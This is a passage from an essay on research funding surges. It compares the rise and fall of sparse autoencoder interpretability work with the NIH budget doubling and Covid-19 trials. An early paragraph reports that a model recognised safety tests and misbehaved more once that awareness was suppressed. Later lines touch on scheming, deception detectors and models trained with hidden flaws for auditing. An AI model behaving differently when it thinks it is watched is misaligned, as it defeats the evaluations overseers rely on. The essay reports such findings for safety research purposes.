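The team stopped prioritising basic research on autoencoders and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. It kept them as a tool because they had quickly revealed accidental patterns in its own datasets, such as brackets at the end of a prompt that could give away which dataset it came from. Kantamneni and colleagues also found such a pattern in a collection of human and AI texts, where one feature led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. They later found that a baseline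 revealed the same problem.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a broader change in the team's approach. Until then the team had pursued the field's original goal of reverse engineering, which the 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes as completely specifying a network's computation. It now starts from a safety problem and chooses a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that should show progress on that problem. Researchers try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only if those fail. They can still explore out of curiosity, but the team aims to stop after about two weeks and look for a task that would confirm what they have found.

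In Anthropic's usual safety tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it thought it was in one. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders didn't beat it despite years of work on them.

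The team made the change partly because recent models do more that is worth studying, such as scheming or recognising tests, and because existing techniques struggle with models that reason at length and use tools. It was also disappointed with progress towards full reverse engineering. It thinks it made significant tactical errors in 2024 by judging autoencoders on how accurately and sparsely they rebuilt activations. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, it learned little about whether autoencoders could make activations readable.

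### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers should still try to understand networks fully. Understanding the actual mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is going on, and the post reports good progress towards circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the model. Some of this progress comes from training models with most of their connections set to zero, so that the circuits are small enough to trace. Google DeepMind accepts that there has been some progress on models built to be interpretable, but sees no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough to use on the most capable models.

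Critics of the pragmatic approach also worry about relying on tasks that researchers can measure today. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* calls the approach appealing but argues that it has a hidden flaw, and others point out that Newton could hardly have listed the uses of mechanics before inventing it. Google DeepMind partly agrees, noting that a lie detector that catches only models that openly plan to lie would do very well on a benchmark but miss careful deception. The team responds by repeatedly checking whether the proxy task still matches the real goal. It is also fairly modest about its conclusion and calls full reverse engineering one bet among several.

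The history of sparse autoencoders supports the pragmatic side on one point. Researchers who wanted full understanding needed a way to measure their progress toward it, and reconstruction error didn't measure that. The history is weaker evidence against the goal of full understanding, since a different method might get further.

Researchers were still pursuing both approaches in 2026. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability. The 2026 study of emotion vectors by Sofroniew and colleagues relied on simple subtraction. Autoencoders remain one tool among many, and researchers keep improving their methods for selecting features and interpreting unstable ones. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) says that the field became miserable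 in 2024 and 2025, that researchers gave up on finding one true technique, and that the field is starting to feel exciting again.

### How much of the testing trainees did

Kantamneni and Engels were MATS fellows in Nanda's stream when they did their study, and MATS lists it among its fellows' research. Engels came up with the core of the design, comparing a practitioner's results with and without autoencoder probes, which is some evidence of independent judgement. The two fellows led the project jointly, but Nanda, the main senior author, gave direction throughout, and Rajamanoharan and the physicist Max Tegmark also advised. Engels also had earlier experience in the subject, as first author of two 2024 papers on how models represent features. By December 2025 Engels was a co-author of Google DeepMind's pragmatic strategy.

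Wu and Arora were doctoral students at Stanford, working with established professors. Paulo and Belrose were at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and Smith and Rajamanoharan were on Google DeepMind's staff. So fellows led one of the four main tests of 2025, and doctoral students led another. People in training did a lot to settle the question, but complete beginners did little of the work, and experienced researchers supervised both trainee-led projects.

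### Duplication and replication

Repeated work can be useful. Replication checks a result in a way that could prove it wrong, for instance with different data or a different task, whereas duplication repeats work whose result is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

Replication mattered a great deal here. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own probing results weren't enough to make them change direction. They changed because other groups had found similar failures, including Kantamneni and colleagues on probing, Wu and colleagues on steering, and Farrell, Lau and Conmy on making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Suppose autoencoders did have a large advantage, and any one test had a 40% chance of missing it because the researchers chose an unsuitable task. The chance that three independent tests would all miss it is

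0.4³ ≈ 6%

A fourth test would lower this to under 3%, and a tenth would add almost nothing.

The real tests were less independent than that, because Kantamneni, Wu and Smith all relied mainly on Gemma Scope. A flaw in those autoencoders could have misled all three groups. Kantamneni and colleagues did repeat their main results with autoencoders that another group had trained for Llama 3.1, which is reassuring. After the first two or three studies, the field would have learned less from another test on Gemma Scope than from a test on autoencoders from another source.

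Much of the work on new variants looks more like duplication. Several groups worked on the same trade-off between accuracy and sparsity at the same time, and the results made no significant difference to probing. But Smith and colleagues thought Matryoshka autoencoders had made real progress on a known flaw, in which a specific feature replaces a general one in some of the cases the general one should cover. It would also be unfair to call every variant after the first redundant, since nobody could have known beforehand which would work best. The waste came mainly from continuing to improve the trade-off before anyone had established that these improvements mattered.

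Better judgement could have caught this sooner. A probing test needs trained autoencoders and some standard classifiers, and smaller versions were possible well before Gemma Scope. Money wasn't the obstacle. *AxBench* used 144 training examples for each of its 2,000 concepts, and generating one example cost less than $0.00006:

2,000 × 144 × $0.00006 ≈ $17

Computing and staff time cost more than that, but a company or fellowship could easily have paid for such a test in early 2024.

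However, the newcomers are hard to blame for the delay. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had some of the most experienced people in the field, were all working on the same method. Some critics had doubted interpretability since at least 2021 and later called the disappointment foreseeable, but they doubted the whole field, which would have been little help in choosing between methods. Newcomers mostly followed the usual advice to extend published work and take problems from their mentors.

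Having so many researchers probably helped to settle the question faster than a few senior teams would have alone. Google DeepMind changed its priorities about 18 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, which is a short time for researchers to turn against their favourite method. Rival groups ran their tests in parallel, and some of the people doing the work were trainees whom a smaller programme might have turned away. The rush also had lasting benefits. MATS reports that a fellow from its summer 2024 cohort co-founded Decode Research, the nonprofit that later hosted the attribution graphs made with Anthropic fellows' tools.

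Redundant research can still train people. Someone who built another variant of a sparse autoencoder learned to run experiments on a model's internals, and Google DeepMind says these skills transfer well to other safety problems. But this mostly produces contributors. People learned about research taste by finding out that the variant didn't matter, and only those who tested it properly or followed those tests closely would have found that out.

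A sudden increase in funding is riskier than the number of trainees alone would suggest, because new contributors depend on mentors to choose their problems, so extra places mostly multiply whatever the mentors already favour. If the mentors are wrong, as many were in 2024, their trainees will be wrong too until somebody runs a good test. A funder can reduce this risk by supporting mentors who disagree with one another and paying for early tests against strong baselines. It can also reward people who publish careful negative results, since a trainee who needs a job has a reason to prefer a new variant that appears to work. Without coordination, ten groups might all test the same autoencoders, much as many small trials tested the same few drugs early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

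## The doubling of the US biomedical research budget, 1998 to 2003

People who enter a field while money is plentiful still need jobs when it runs short. Interpretability is too young for us to know what happens to them, but US biomedical research offers a precedent. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, and then let it stagnate.

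### Five years of growth, then a freeze

The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rose from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003, or nearly 15% a year. According to *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, the size and speed of the increase surprised biomedical scientists, including postdocs, who have a doctorate but still work in someone else's laboratory. *Be Careful What You Wish For* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2008) puts the increase at 66%, or about 11% a year, after adjusting for the rising cost of biomedical research. On the same measure, spending fell by 10.9% between 2004 and 2007. By 2014 the NIH had at least 25% less to spend in real terms than in 2003, according to *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws* (Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues, 2014).

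That was less than the NIH would have had without any doubling. Before 1998 its budget had grown by 3.3% a year in real terms, according to The Finch and Pea's *All trace of the doubled NIH budget has vanished* (2013). If the 1998 budget counts as 1, the budgets in 2014 are roughly:

doubling, then decline: 1.66 × 0.75 ≈ 1.25

steady growth: 1.033¹⁶ ≈ 1.68

Laboratories did have extra money for about a decade in between, so the doubling still paid for a lot of research.

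Young scientists fared badly over the same period. The table combines figures from Freeman and Van Reenen, Alberts and colleagues, and *The Aging of Biomedical Research in the United States*.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of grant applications that succeed | about 30% | low teens (2014) |
| Average age at first major NIH grant | 37.3 (mid-1980s) | 42.9 (2005) |
| Share of grants going to scientists aged 35 or under | 22% (1980) | 3% (2005) |
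| Average age of all lead scientists on NIH grants | 39 (1980) | 51 (2008) |
| New investigators' wait for federal funding | 1 year (1980) | 4–5 years (2014) |

Grant holders had been getting older since at least the 1970s, and doubling the budget didn't reverse that trend.

The fall in success rates has more to do with the freeze. During the doubling, NIH awards grew about as fast as applications, and Freeman and Van Reenen put the success rate at roughly 25%. From 2003 to 2006, the NIH cut the number of new awards by 20%. If applications had held steady, the success rate would have dropped to 20%. But scientists who feared losing their laboratories applied more often, which pushed the rate down further and left them less time for research.

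### Why trainees multiplied faster than independent jobs

Graduate students and postdocs do most biomedical research. Scientists who win grants hire them because they cost less than permanent staff, and their results help win the next grant. Alberts and colleagues argue that, as a result, most successful scientists train far more people than are needed to replace them. Harold Varmus, one of Alberts's three co-authors, was running the NIH when the doubling began.

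Universities also had reasons to expand. The government paid them overheads on grant-funded salaries and let them count debt payments on new buildings towards those overheads. Universities built laboratories and filled them with people whose pay depended on winning more grants.

The new money reached trainees within a few years. American universities couldn't produce extra PhDs that fast, so laboratories hired people with doctorates from abroad. According to *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, these hires accounted for much of the rise in postdocs. By 2014 the United States had more than 40,000 biomedical postdocs, while its universities awarded about 8,000 doctorates a year in the biological sciences.

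Independent jobs also grew at first. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* reports that the number of medical school staff with PhDs rose by 48% between 1993 and 2004, then levelled off. But much of the growth was in jobs that depended on grants, and the number of staff paid from universities' own funds stagnated. Even among winners of a prestigious NIH fellowship who began it between 1992 and 1994, only 27% had a tenured or tenure-track job eight years later.

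In most occupations, bad job prospects deter people from entering until the supply of workers matches demand again. The demographer Michael Teitelbaum observed that this wasn't happening in biomedicine. Alberts and colleagues say this was because American laboratories still offered foreign applicants more than they could get at home, and because many people simply want to do this work. According to *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, Teitelbaum called the gap between the demand for research money and its supply a "structural disequilibrium".

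Waiting also slows people's development as researchers. Postdocs spend some of their most productive years on a laboratory head's projects before they can pursue their own ideas. During that time they remain contributors and get little practice in choosing problems, which they need to become independent. Paying for more trainees can therefore delay the experience a funder hopes to create.

Freeman and Van Reenen explain the crisis after 2003 with the accelerator model, which economists use to explain why investment swings more than output does. The number of jobs depends on the size of the budget, but the number of openings depends mainly on how fast the budget is growing. Suppose a budget supports 1,000 researchers, of whom 5% leave each year:

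| Change in budget that year | Researchers it supports | Openings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 |
| +10% | 1,100 | 150 |
| +10% | 1,210 | 165 |
| None | 1,210 | about 60 |
| −5% | about 1,150 | 0 |

Openings fall by more than 60% as soon as the budget stops growing, and a small cut then removes them entirely. Someone who starts a doctorate when there are 165 openings may finish it when there are none.

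### Higher pay or more researchers

The NIH's money produced more trainees because laboratories could recruit them from abroad. When employers can't find more people, extra money raises pay instead. The economist Paul Romer sets out the arithmetic in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001). If salaries are the only cost,

research spending = number of researchers × average pay

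Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers paid $100,000 each, and funders raise total spending from $100 million to $120 million. The number of researchers this adds depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when pay rises by 1%.

| Elasticity | Researchers | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $120,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,063 | $113,000 |
| 2 | 1,129 | $106,000 |
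| Unlimited | 1,200 | $100,000 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, 20% more money buys only 6% more researchers. Economists call supply inelastic when the elasticity is below 1.

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that the supply of American scientists and engineers was quite inelastic. Between 1980 and 1984, during a defence build-up, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy. Goolsbee's estimates, as Romer reports them, imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what government research spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Employers who get no government money have to match the higher pay, so they can afford less research. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reported that most of the money went into salaries,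 but Goolsbee's own summary refers only to "a significant fraction".

These effects are mostly short-run, because higher pay can attract students who qualify years later. Romer doubted that it attracted many. His assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for application materials, and none supplied information on the range of salaries their graduates earned, while seven out of ten business schools did so at the first request. Immigrants responded much more strongly than Americans to new places. From 1986 to 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates US universities awarded each year doubled from 4,500 to 9,000 for foreigners and rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 for citizens.

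Later work is somewhat more encouraging. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) studied industries in rich countries and firms in France. According to a summary quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, 10% more government research money led to 4.3% more private research spending, and firms both hired more researchers and paid more for labour.

Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025), in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, measured the supply of new researchers directly. Congress often gives the US Department of Energy more or less money for a technology than the department requested, partly for political reasons unrelated to the science. Using the unpredictable part of these differences, they estimated that 10% more funding leads to 2% to 4% more doctoral dissertations on that technology. Each extra dissertation cost $3 million to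 $6 million, though the same money also paid for research. The results are preliminary, but they suggest that funding creates new researchers, though their number grows by a much smaller percentage than the funding.

### What the extra money produced

Freeman and Van Reenen saw no dramatic outpouring of good research from the doubling. The number of biomedical papers from US laboratories kept growing after 1999, but not noticeably faster than before. The Scientist's *Is the NIH budget saturated* took this as a sign of inefficient spending, while accepting that the NIH was funding some great science. But paper counts are a poor test because they count major and minor discoveries equally.

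The case for the spending is stronger in the studies that Sampat reviews in *Taking Stock*. One compared research areas that received more or less NIH money because of quirks in how the agency ranks applications. An extra $10 million led to 2.3 more patents by private companies. If that rate held for the whole increase, each year at the doubled budget would have produced about

($13.5 billion ÷ $10 million) × 2.3 ≈ 3,100 patents

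The rate was probably lower for such a large and sudden increase, since the best projects tend to get money first.

Another study examined drugs approved between 2000 and 2023 to estimate the effect of a 40% smaller NIH budget, a cut that would nearly reverse the doubling. About half of the drugs had a patent citing research from a grant that the smaller agency wouldn't have funded. A citation doesn't prove that the drug depended on the research, and somebody else might have done the work. Even so, some of the weaker applications that a larger budget pays for evidently led to useful research.

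There is also evidence that NIH funding can produce researchers. Jacob and Lefgren used applicants' scores to separate the effect of winning an NIH postdoctoral fellowship from the quality of the winners. Sampat reports that the fellowship affected how much winners published and whether they stayed active in research. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for Nanda's stream or MATS.

### Did the growth or the stop do more harm?

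Freeman and Van Reenen think a funding surge causes the most trouble when it ends. After the doubling, the NIH's own laboratories cut their lead scientists, who had numbered more than 1,000, by 9%. Scientists who had won their first independent grants during the doubling faced much harsher competition when they had to renew them. But Garrison and Deschamps (2014), in *NIH research funding and early career physician scientists*, found that the budget growth had temporarily halted a long decline in the number of doctors going into research.

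Alberts and colleagues blame the expectation of endless growth. They date the strain to around 1990, well before the doubling, and argue that the system absorbs any increase and then needs another. A rough calculation supports them. If funding per laboratory stays the same and a career as a laboratory head lasts 30 years, growth of 3.3% a year multiplies the number of laboratories by

1.033³⁰ ≈ 2.6

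Each scientist could then train two or three people who go on to run laboratories, compared with one when there is no growth. Because scientists routinely train more than one, there would eventually have been too many trainees for the available positions even without the doubling. The doubling made the problem worse by adding trainees just before growth stopped. Slower growth would have given universities and students more time to adjust, but it wouldn't have fixed the imbalance.

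### What carries over to interpretability

In interpretability, as in biomedicine, the effect of funding on the supply of researchers depends on their level of experience. MATS already has far more applicants than places, so funding can bring in many more beginners without higher stipends. The supply of supervisors is much less elastic, so a sudden increase in funding for them would mostly raise their pay.

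Interpretability has a weaker built-in tendency than biomedicine to train too many people. A biomedical laboratory head needs trainees to get the work done, whereas MATS mentors have mostly said an extra fellow would slow them down. Companies that want their fellows' research have more reason to expand their fellowships.

Training in interpretability is also much shorter. A biomedical scientist may be over 40 before learning that there is no money for an independent laboratory, while someone who leaves interpretability after a one-year fellowship has lost little and can use their programming skills elsewhere. But short training also lets a funder train too many people faster, since hundreds of new contributors could be looking for work within a year.

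Equipment is a smaller obstacle. Someone who loses a grant can still study small open models on one graphics card, and a training programme can rent an office instead of borrowing to build laboratories. Research on the largest models needs a computing budget, so a funding freeze would hurt it more.

Jobs outside universities only partly protect researchers when funding slows. In biomedicine, more of the elite fellows from 1992–94 ended up in industry than in tenured research posts, but Alberts and colleagues describe slowdowns in industry, government and universities. AI companies could cut back on interpretability at the same time as donors, especially if both depend on the fortunes of the AI industry. MATS is particularly exposed because it depends heavily on one funder.

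Private funders can spread a surge over several years, whereas the NIH has to spend each year's budget within the year. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to each grant for the university to save, so that it can support researchers when funding levels off. A donor with $100 million for interpretability could promise $20 million a year for five years. Nanda went from newcomer to team leader in about four years, so the quickest of the first recruits might be supervising others before the money ran out.

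## Covid-19 research in 2020 and 2021: experienced scientists redirected in an emergency

When Covid-19 spread in early 2020, there was no time to spend four years training new researchers, so people who were already scientists and doctors did the work. Hundreds of thousands of them took up the subject within months. Other researchers measured their output, and no other surge of research after a sudden shock has such good data.

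### Who joined in

*The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* (Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel et al., 2021) counted 210,863 papers on Covid-19 by August 1, 2021, 3.7% of everything scientists had published since the start of 2020. The papers had 720,801 authors. Among scientists with at least five full papers in their careers, 245,222 published on Covid-19 for the first time in 2020. HIV research never gained more than 17,968 new authors in a year.

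Scientists from all 174 subfields in the study's classification published on Covid-19. About 28% of the established scientists among them published their Covid-19 work mainly outside the three subfields they knew best. A specialist in solar cells, for example, wrote about how the disease spread among healthcare workers. Funding also arrived quickly. Ioannidis and colleagues cite an estimate of $14 billion for direct research by June 2021, about as much as the doubling had added to the NIH's annual budget.

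These figures overstate how much effort moved to Covid-19 research. Letters, notes and editorials made up 22% of the papers, and a scientist could write one in an afternoon without dropping other work.

Of the most-cited 2% of scientists in each subfield, 18.7% published on Covid-19, compared with 9.3% of all established authors. Inexperience therefore can't fully explain why much of the research was poor, though many of these scientists had gained their experience in other fields.

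### How good the papers were

In *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*, Jung, Di Santo and colleagues (2021) paired 539 clinical papers on Covid-19 from before mid-May 2020 with papers on other subjects. The papers in each pair came from the same journal and used the same type of study, but the comparison paper was a year older. The researchers scored both papers on standard checklists.

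| | Covid-19 papers | Earlier papers |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from submission to acceptance | 13 days | 110 days |
| Case series (patients described without a comparison group), out of 5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Cohort studies (groups followed over time), out of 8 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Case–control studies (sick people compared with others), out of 8 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Diagnostic studies with a low risk of bias | 23% | 45% |
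| Worked out the sample size in advance (excluding case series) | 1.5% | 11.5% |

Part of the gap was unavoidable, because nobody could follow patients for a year when the disease was a few months old. In the case series, 57% of the Covid-19 papers followed patients for long enough, compared with 97% of the earlier ones. Follow-up accounts for 0.4 points of the one-point difference. But the Covid-19 papers also did worse at selecting patients and establishing what had happened to them, and researchers can do both well in a hurry.

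*Following the science?* (2021) compared Covid-19 papers with other papers that four leading medical journals published in the same few months. Reviewers judged 33% of the Covid-19 papers to have a low risk of bias, against 73% of the others. Even these journals evidently lowered their standards for Covid-19 research or had weaker papers to choose from.

However, *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* (2023) found that pandemic trials may have been no worse designed than earlier ones, and better in some respects. It criticises Jung and colleagues for not adjusting for other differences, such as whether a trial was at an early stage. Standards before the pandemic were also low. Glasziou, Sanders and Hoffmann (2020), in *Waste in covid-19 research*, cite an earlier estimate that up to 85% of medical research was wasted because of poor questions, design, conduct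 or reporting. Haste seems to have made the observational studies worse, while the trials seem mostly to have repeated old faults on a much larger scale.

### Hundreds of trials that were too small

A randomised trial assigns patients to groups by chance, so the groups should be similar apart from the treatment. Researchers had registered 2,814 randomised trials for Covid-19 by February 2021, according to *Challenges and lessons learned from Covid-19 trials* (Janiaud, Hemkens and Ioannidis, 2021). Only 18% of these trials had a planned size of more than 500 patients.

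Janet Woodcock, who directed the US government's work on Covid-19 treatments, said that just 5% of more than 400 trials were randomised and large enough to give a reliable answer (PharmTech, 2021). Some months earlier, Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 should force soul searching over fragmented US clinical trials system* had quoted her estimate of 6% for trial arms, the groups of patients within a trial who get the same treatment. *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* (2022) rated 29.9% of early trials as informative, but it used different criteria.

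The number of patients a trial needs depends on how many would die anyway. If a fraction *p* of untreated patients die and a drug lowers this to *q*, each arm needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

The 7.85 comes from two conventions, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a drug that cuts deaths by a quarter, from 20% to 15%, the formula gives about 900 patients per arm. If only 10% of untreated patients die, each arm needs about 2,000. *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* gives almost the same numbers, but found that the median randomised trial planned for 134 patients per arm. In a trial that small, a drug that cut deaths from 20% to 15% would save about seven lives, a difference that could easily be luck, and the trial would have roughly a one in five chance of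 detecting the benefit.

Many of these trials also tested the same drug. Researchers posted the first study of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine on March 20, 2020. It covered 46 patients, was not randomised and used inappropriate analyses, according to Glasziou and colleagues. In less than eight weeks, other teams registered 135 more studies of the drug. By then the register listed 145 hydroxychloroquine trials. Of these, 32 planned to enrol 100 patients or fewer, 10 had no control group and only 50 seemed to involve more than one centre.

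Axfors, Schmitt and colleagues (2021), in *Mortality outcomes with hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine in COVID-19*, later tried to rescue something from these efforts. They found 146 randomised trials of hydroxychloroquine or its relative chloroquine, wrote to the investigators, and ended up with usable data from 28. Patients who got hydroxychloroquine had 11% higher odds of dying, with a plausible range of 2% to 20%. Two large trials, RECOVERY in Britain and the World Health Organization's SOLIDARITY, supplied 6,569 of the 10,012 patients in that analysis. The other 24 trials averaged

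(10,012 − 6,569) ÷ 24 ≈ 143 patients

Together, those 24 trials had enough patients for almost two properly sized trials of other drugs, assuming a 20% death rate.

Testing hydroxychloroquine made sense because it was a familiar pill with promising laboratory results. A second and third large trial would also have been useful, since any one trial can go wrong. But later repetitions added very little, as with sparse autoencoders, and they drew on a limited supply of patients. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* found that 169 smaller trials were testing the same treatments as 11 trials with more than 5,000 participants each.

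Meanwhile, researchers neglected other questions. In May 2020 Glasziou and colleagues found only two registered trials of masks, and none of social distancing or hand hygiene, although countries were relying on these measures. Yet at least five teams were reviewing the existing evidence on masks at the same time, and nobody was responsible for telling them about one another.

### How RECOVERY shared out expert judgement

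The same kind of doctors achieved much more in the RECOVERY trial, with a better design. A small group at the University of Oxford, led by Peter Horby and Martin Landray, chose the first treatments, wrote one protocol for the whole country and set an unambiguous main outcome, death within 28 days.

A doctor in an ordinary hospital then had little to do beyond normal care. The doctor asked a patient for consent and entered a few details on a website. The website excluded any treatment that was unsuitable for the patient or unavailable at the hospital, then randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or with one of the remaining treatments. Staff gave the drug openly, without a placebo. They filled in one short form when the patient died, went home or reached day 28, and the organisers got much of the other information from national health records.

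An independent committee checked the results as they came in. Once it was clear whether a drug worked, the organisers could close that arm and add another drug to the same trial, without having to recruit hospitals and set up a new study each time.

In less than two months, RECOVERY enrolled more than 9,000 patients at 173 centres, as Glasziou and colleagues reported, or about 52 per centre. In June 2020, some three months after the first patient joined, the organisers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. They had assigned 2,104 patients to the drug and 4,321 to usual care alone. Their published results show how many died within 28 days:

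| Patients when they joined the trial | Dexamethasone | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen but not a ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Not on oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All | 22.9% | 25.7% |

Dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight ventilated patients. It didn't help patients who needed no oxygen and may have harmed them, though that difference could be due to chance. An average centre running its own trial on 52 patients, half of them on the drug, could have expected less than one fewer death in the treated group. No single hospital could have discovered the benefit or identified which patients got it.

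The design worked because only a few people needed experience in running trials. They chose the outcome, the comparison and the number of patients once for everyone. Thousands of doctors already had the skills to treat patients and record whether they survived, so even those who had never designed a study could contribute data as good as a professor's.

### Why other shared trials did less well

A shared protocol alone did not ensure a trial's success. BioCentury's *Mastering master protocols* looked at 16 trials that tested several treatments under one protocol and found that most fell short. The exceptions were RECOVERY and REMAP-CAP, an international trial in intensive care units. According to Derek Angus, a critical-care researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, those two and a joint trial by three research networks enrolled more than 50,000 patients in about a year. Their results led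 to most of the World Health Organization's Covid-19 treatment guidelines.

Britain already had research staff in its hospitals and a national health service with linked records. The United States had more money but fragmented records and few hospitals where research was part of ordinary care. Stern and Trusheim (2024), in *Transformation of the Clinical Trial Enterprise*, found that the United States therefore had to depend on evidence from Britain, Israel and elsewhere. They conclude that a shared trial's speed depends on its design, governance and technical infrastructure.

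American officials largely agreed. In workshop slides collected in the Reagan-Udall Foundation's *COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2021), they described early treatment research as "scattershot" and recommended keeping a network of trial sites ready between emergencies. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, warned that well-meant but underpowered trials can do more harm than good. The NIH had set up a partnership with companies in April 2020 to choose drugs and write shared protocols, but by then hundreds of separate trials had begun.

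### Vaccines

Vaccine developers were also fast, mainly because they had done much of the difficult research before the pandemic. Scientists at the NIH and several universities had studied the related coronavirus that causes MERS, and by 2017 they had found a way to hold its spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. Other researchers had spent well over a decade learning to use messenger RNA to deliver genetic instructions to cells, and the NIH was already working with Moderna on how to respond to a new virus. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine in mid-March. At Oxford, Sarah Gilbert's team adapted a vaccine design it had already tried against MERS.

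Money made a large difference from that point. Governments paid companies to build factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and to prepare each stage of testing before the previous one had finished. According to Glasziou and colleagues, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which already had funding and a way to coordinate vaccine projects, supported eight candidates in parallel. Governments could speed up the work by accepting that some of this spending would be wasted, but no amount of money could have bought the earlier research on coronaviruses in March 2020.

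### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

Scientists moved to Covid-19 research in large numbers, but they are normally reluctant to change subject. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated how much money it takes to persuade them. The NIH sometimes issues a funding call for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and sets aside about $2 million to $3 million for it. Myers measured how close each scientist's earlier work was to the topic of each call, then looked at who applied. The more money it takes to attract applicants from distant fields, the more reluctant scientists must be to change topic.

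Scientists mostly applied when a call was close to what they already did. From their choices, Myers inferred that a scientist would expect about $4 million in research funds in return for changing their work by 30%, a common amount of change in the data. None of the NIH's usual grants is that large. He also compared winners with applicants of equal quality who missed out because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more and moved towards the NIH's topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

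At $4 million each, $100 million would redirect only 25 scientists. The cost in interpretability is probably much lower, because biomedical grants also have to pay for laboratories and staff. The published version of the study, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), found that the extra cost of targeted grants may be more than offset because more productive scientists apply for them.

Many of the scientists who took up Covid-19 without $4 million hardly changed fields, since 72% of the established authors published mainly in one of their usual subfields. Others added a paper or two to their normal work. Scientists took up the subject because lockdowns had closed many laboratories, the work brought attention and citations, and they wanted to help. Few of these reasons would keep someone in a new field for years, and a funder can't create the urgency of a pandemic. An AI incident might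 create some of that urgency, most likely among people who already work on language models and have the least to learn.

Myers knew of no grant meant solely to help scientists change their laboratory's focus. Funders nearly always pay for results, which encourages scientists to apply their old methods to the new subject straight away. The residencies at MATS and Anthropic come closer to supporting the change itself.

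### Which interpretability work could use a shared protocol

Nanda's mentoring takes 18 hours of meetings for every pair of trainees, however many pairs there are. A shared protocol takes a lot of expert time to design and much less for each additional team. Suppose the design takes 500 hours, and checking each pair's work takes one hour. The two approaches then need the same amount of expert time when the number of pairs is

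500 ÷ (18 − 1) ≈ 29

For 10 pairs, mentoring takes far less time than the protocol, but for 100 pairs it takes 1,800 hours and the protocol takes 600. The 500 hours are a guess, but whatever the exact figure, the protocol will save more time as the number of people grows.

Replication would suit this approach well. A few experienced researchers could choose a published claim, such as that a probe detects deception, and specify the models, baselines and test data. Each team should then test the claim on a different model or type of deception, because most of the autoencoder tests of 2025 were limited by using the same materials. RECOVERY had a similar weakness. Axfors and colleagues note that both it and SOLIDARITY used relatively high doses of hydroxychloroquine, so the combined result is weaker evidence about low doses.

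Shared test models could give interpretability research a measure of success closer to RECOVERY's clear outcome. Organisers could train a model to have a hidden flaw, then ask many teams to find it with different methods. Because the organisers know what the flaw is, they could score every team the same way. A method that finds planted flaws may still miss those that arise naturally, so somebody would have to check that the test models resemble real ones.

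Such projects can use only a limited number of people. RECOVERY needed a doctor at every bedside, but a program can often run an interpretability protocol that is precise enough for a beginner to follow. Recruiting 113 teams for the 113 datasets in Kantamneni and Engels's probing study, for instance, would have been pointless. Extra people are more useful for work where each case needs some thought, such as writing realistic test situations, searching for a hidden flaw or working out why a method failed on one model.

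A common benchmark can also spread bad judgement as efficiently as good judgement, as the reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders did. RECOVERY avoided this mistake because it measured whether patients lived, which was the outcome everyone cared about. Interpretability rarely has such a measure. Before recruiting dozens of teams, the organisers of a shared project should therefore test whether a better score on their benchmark helps with a real safety problem.

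Some of the most valuable work can't be written into a protocol, such as noticing an odd result and deciding that it deserves a month of work, or inventing a method for models that existing techniques can't handle. These tasks need people with research taste, and a shared protocol helps mainly by freeing some of their time.

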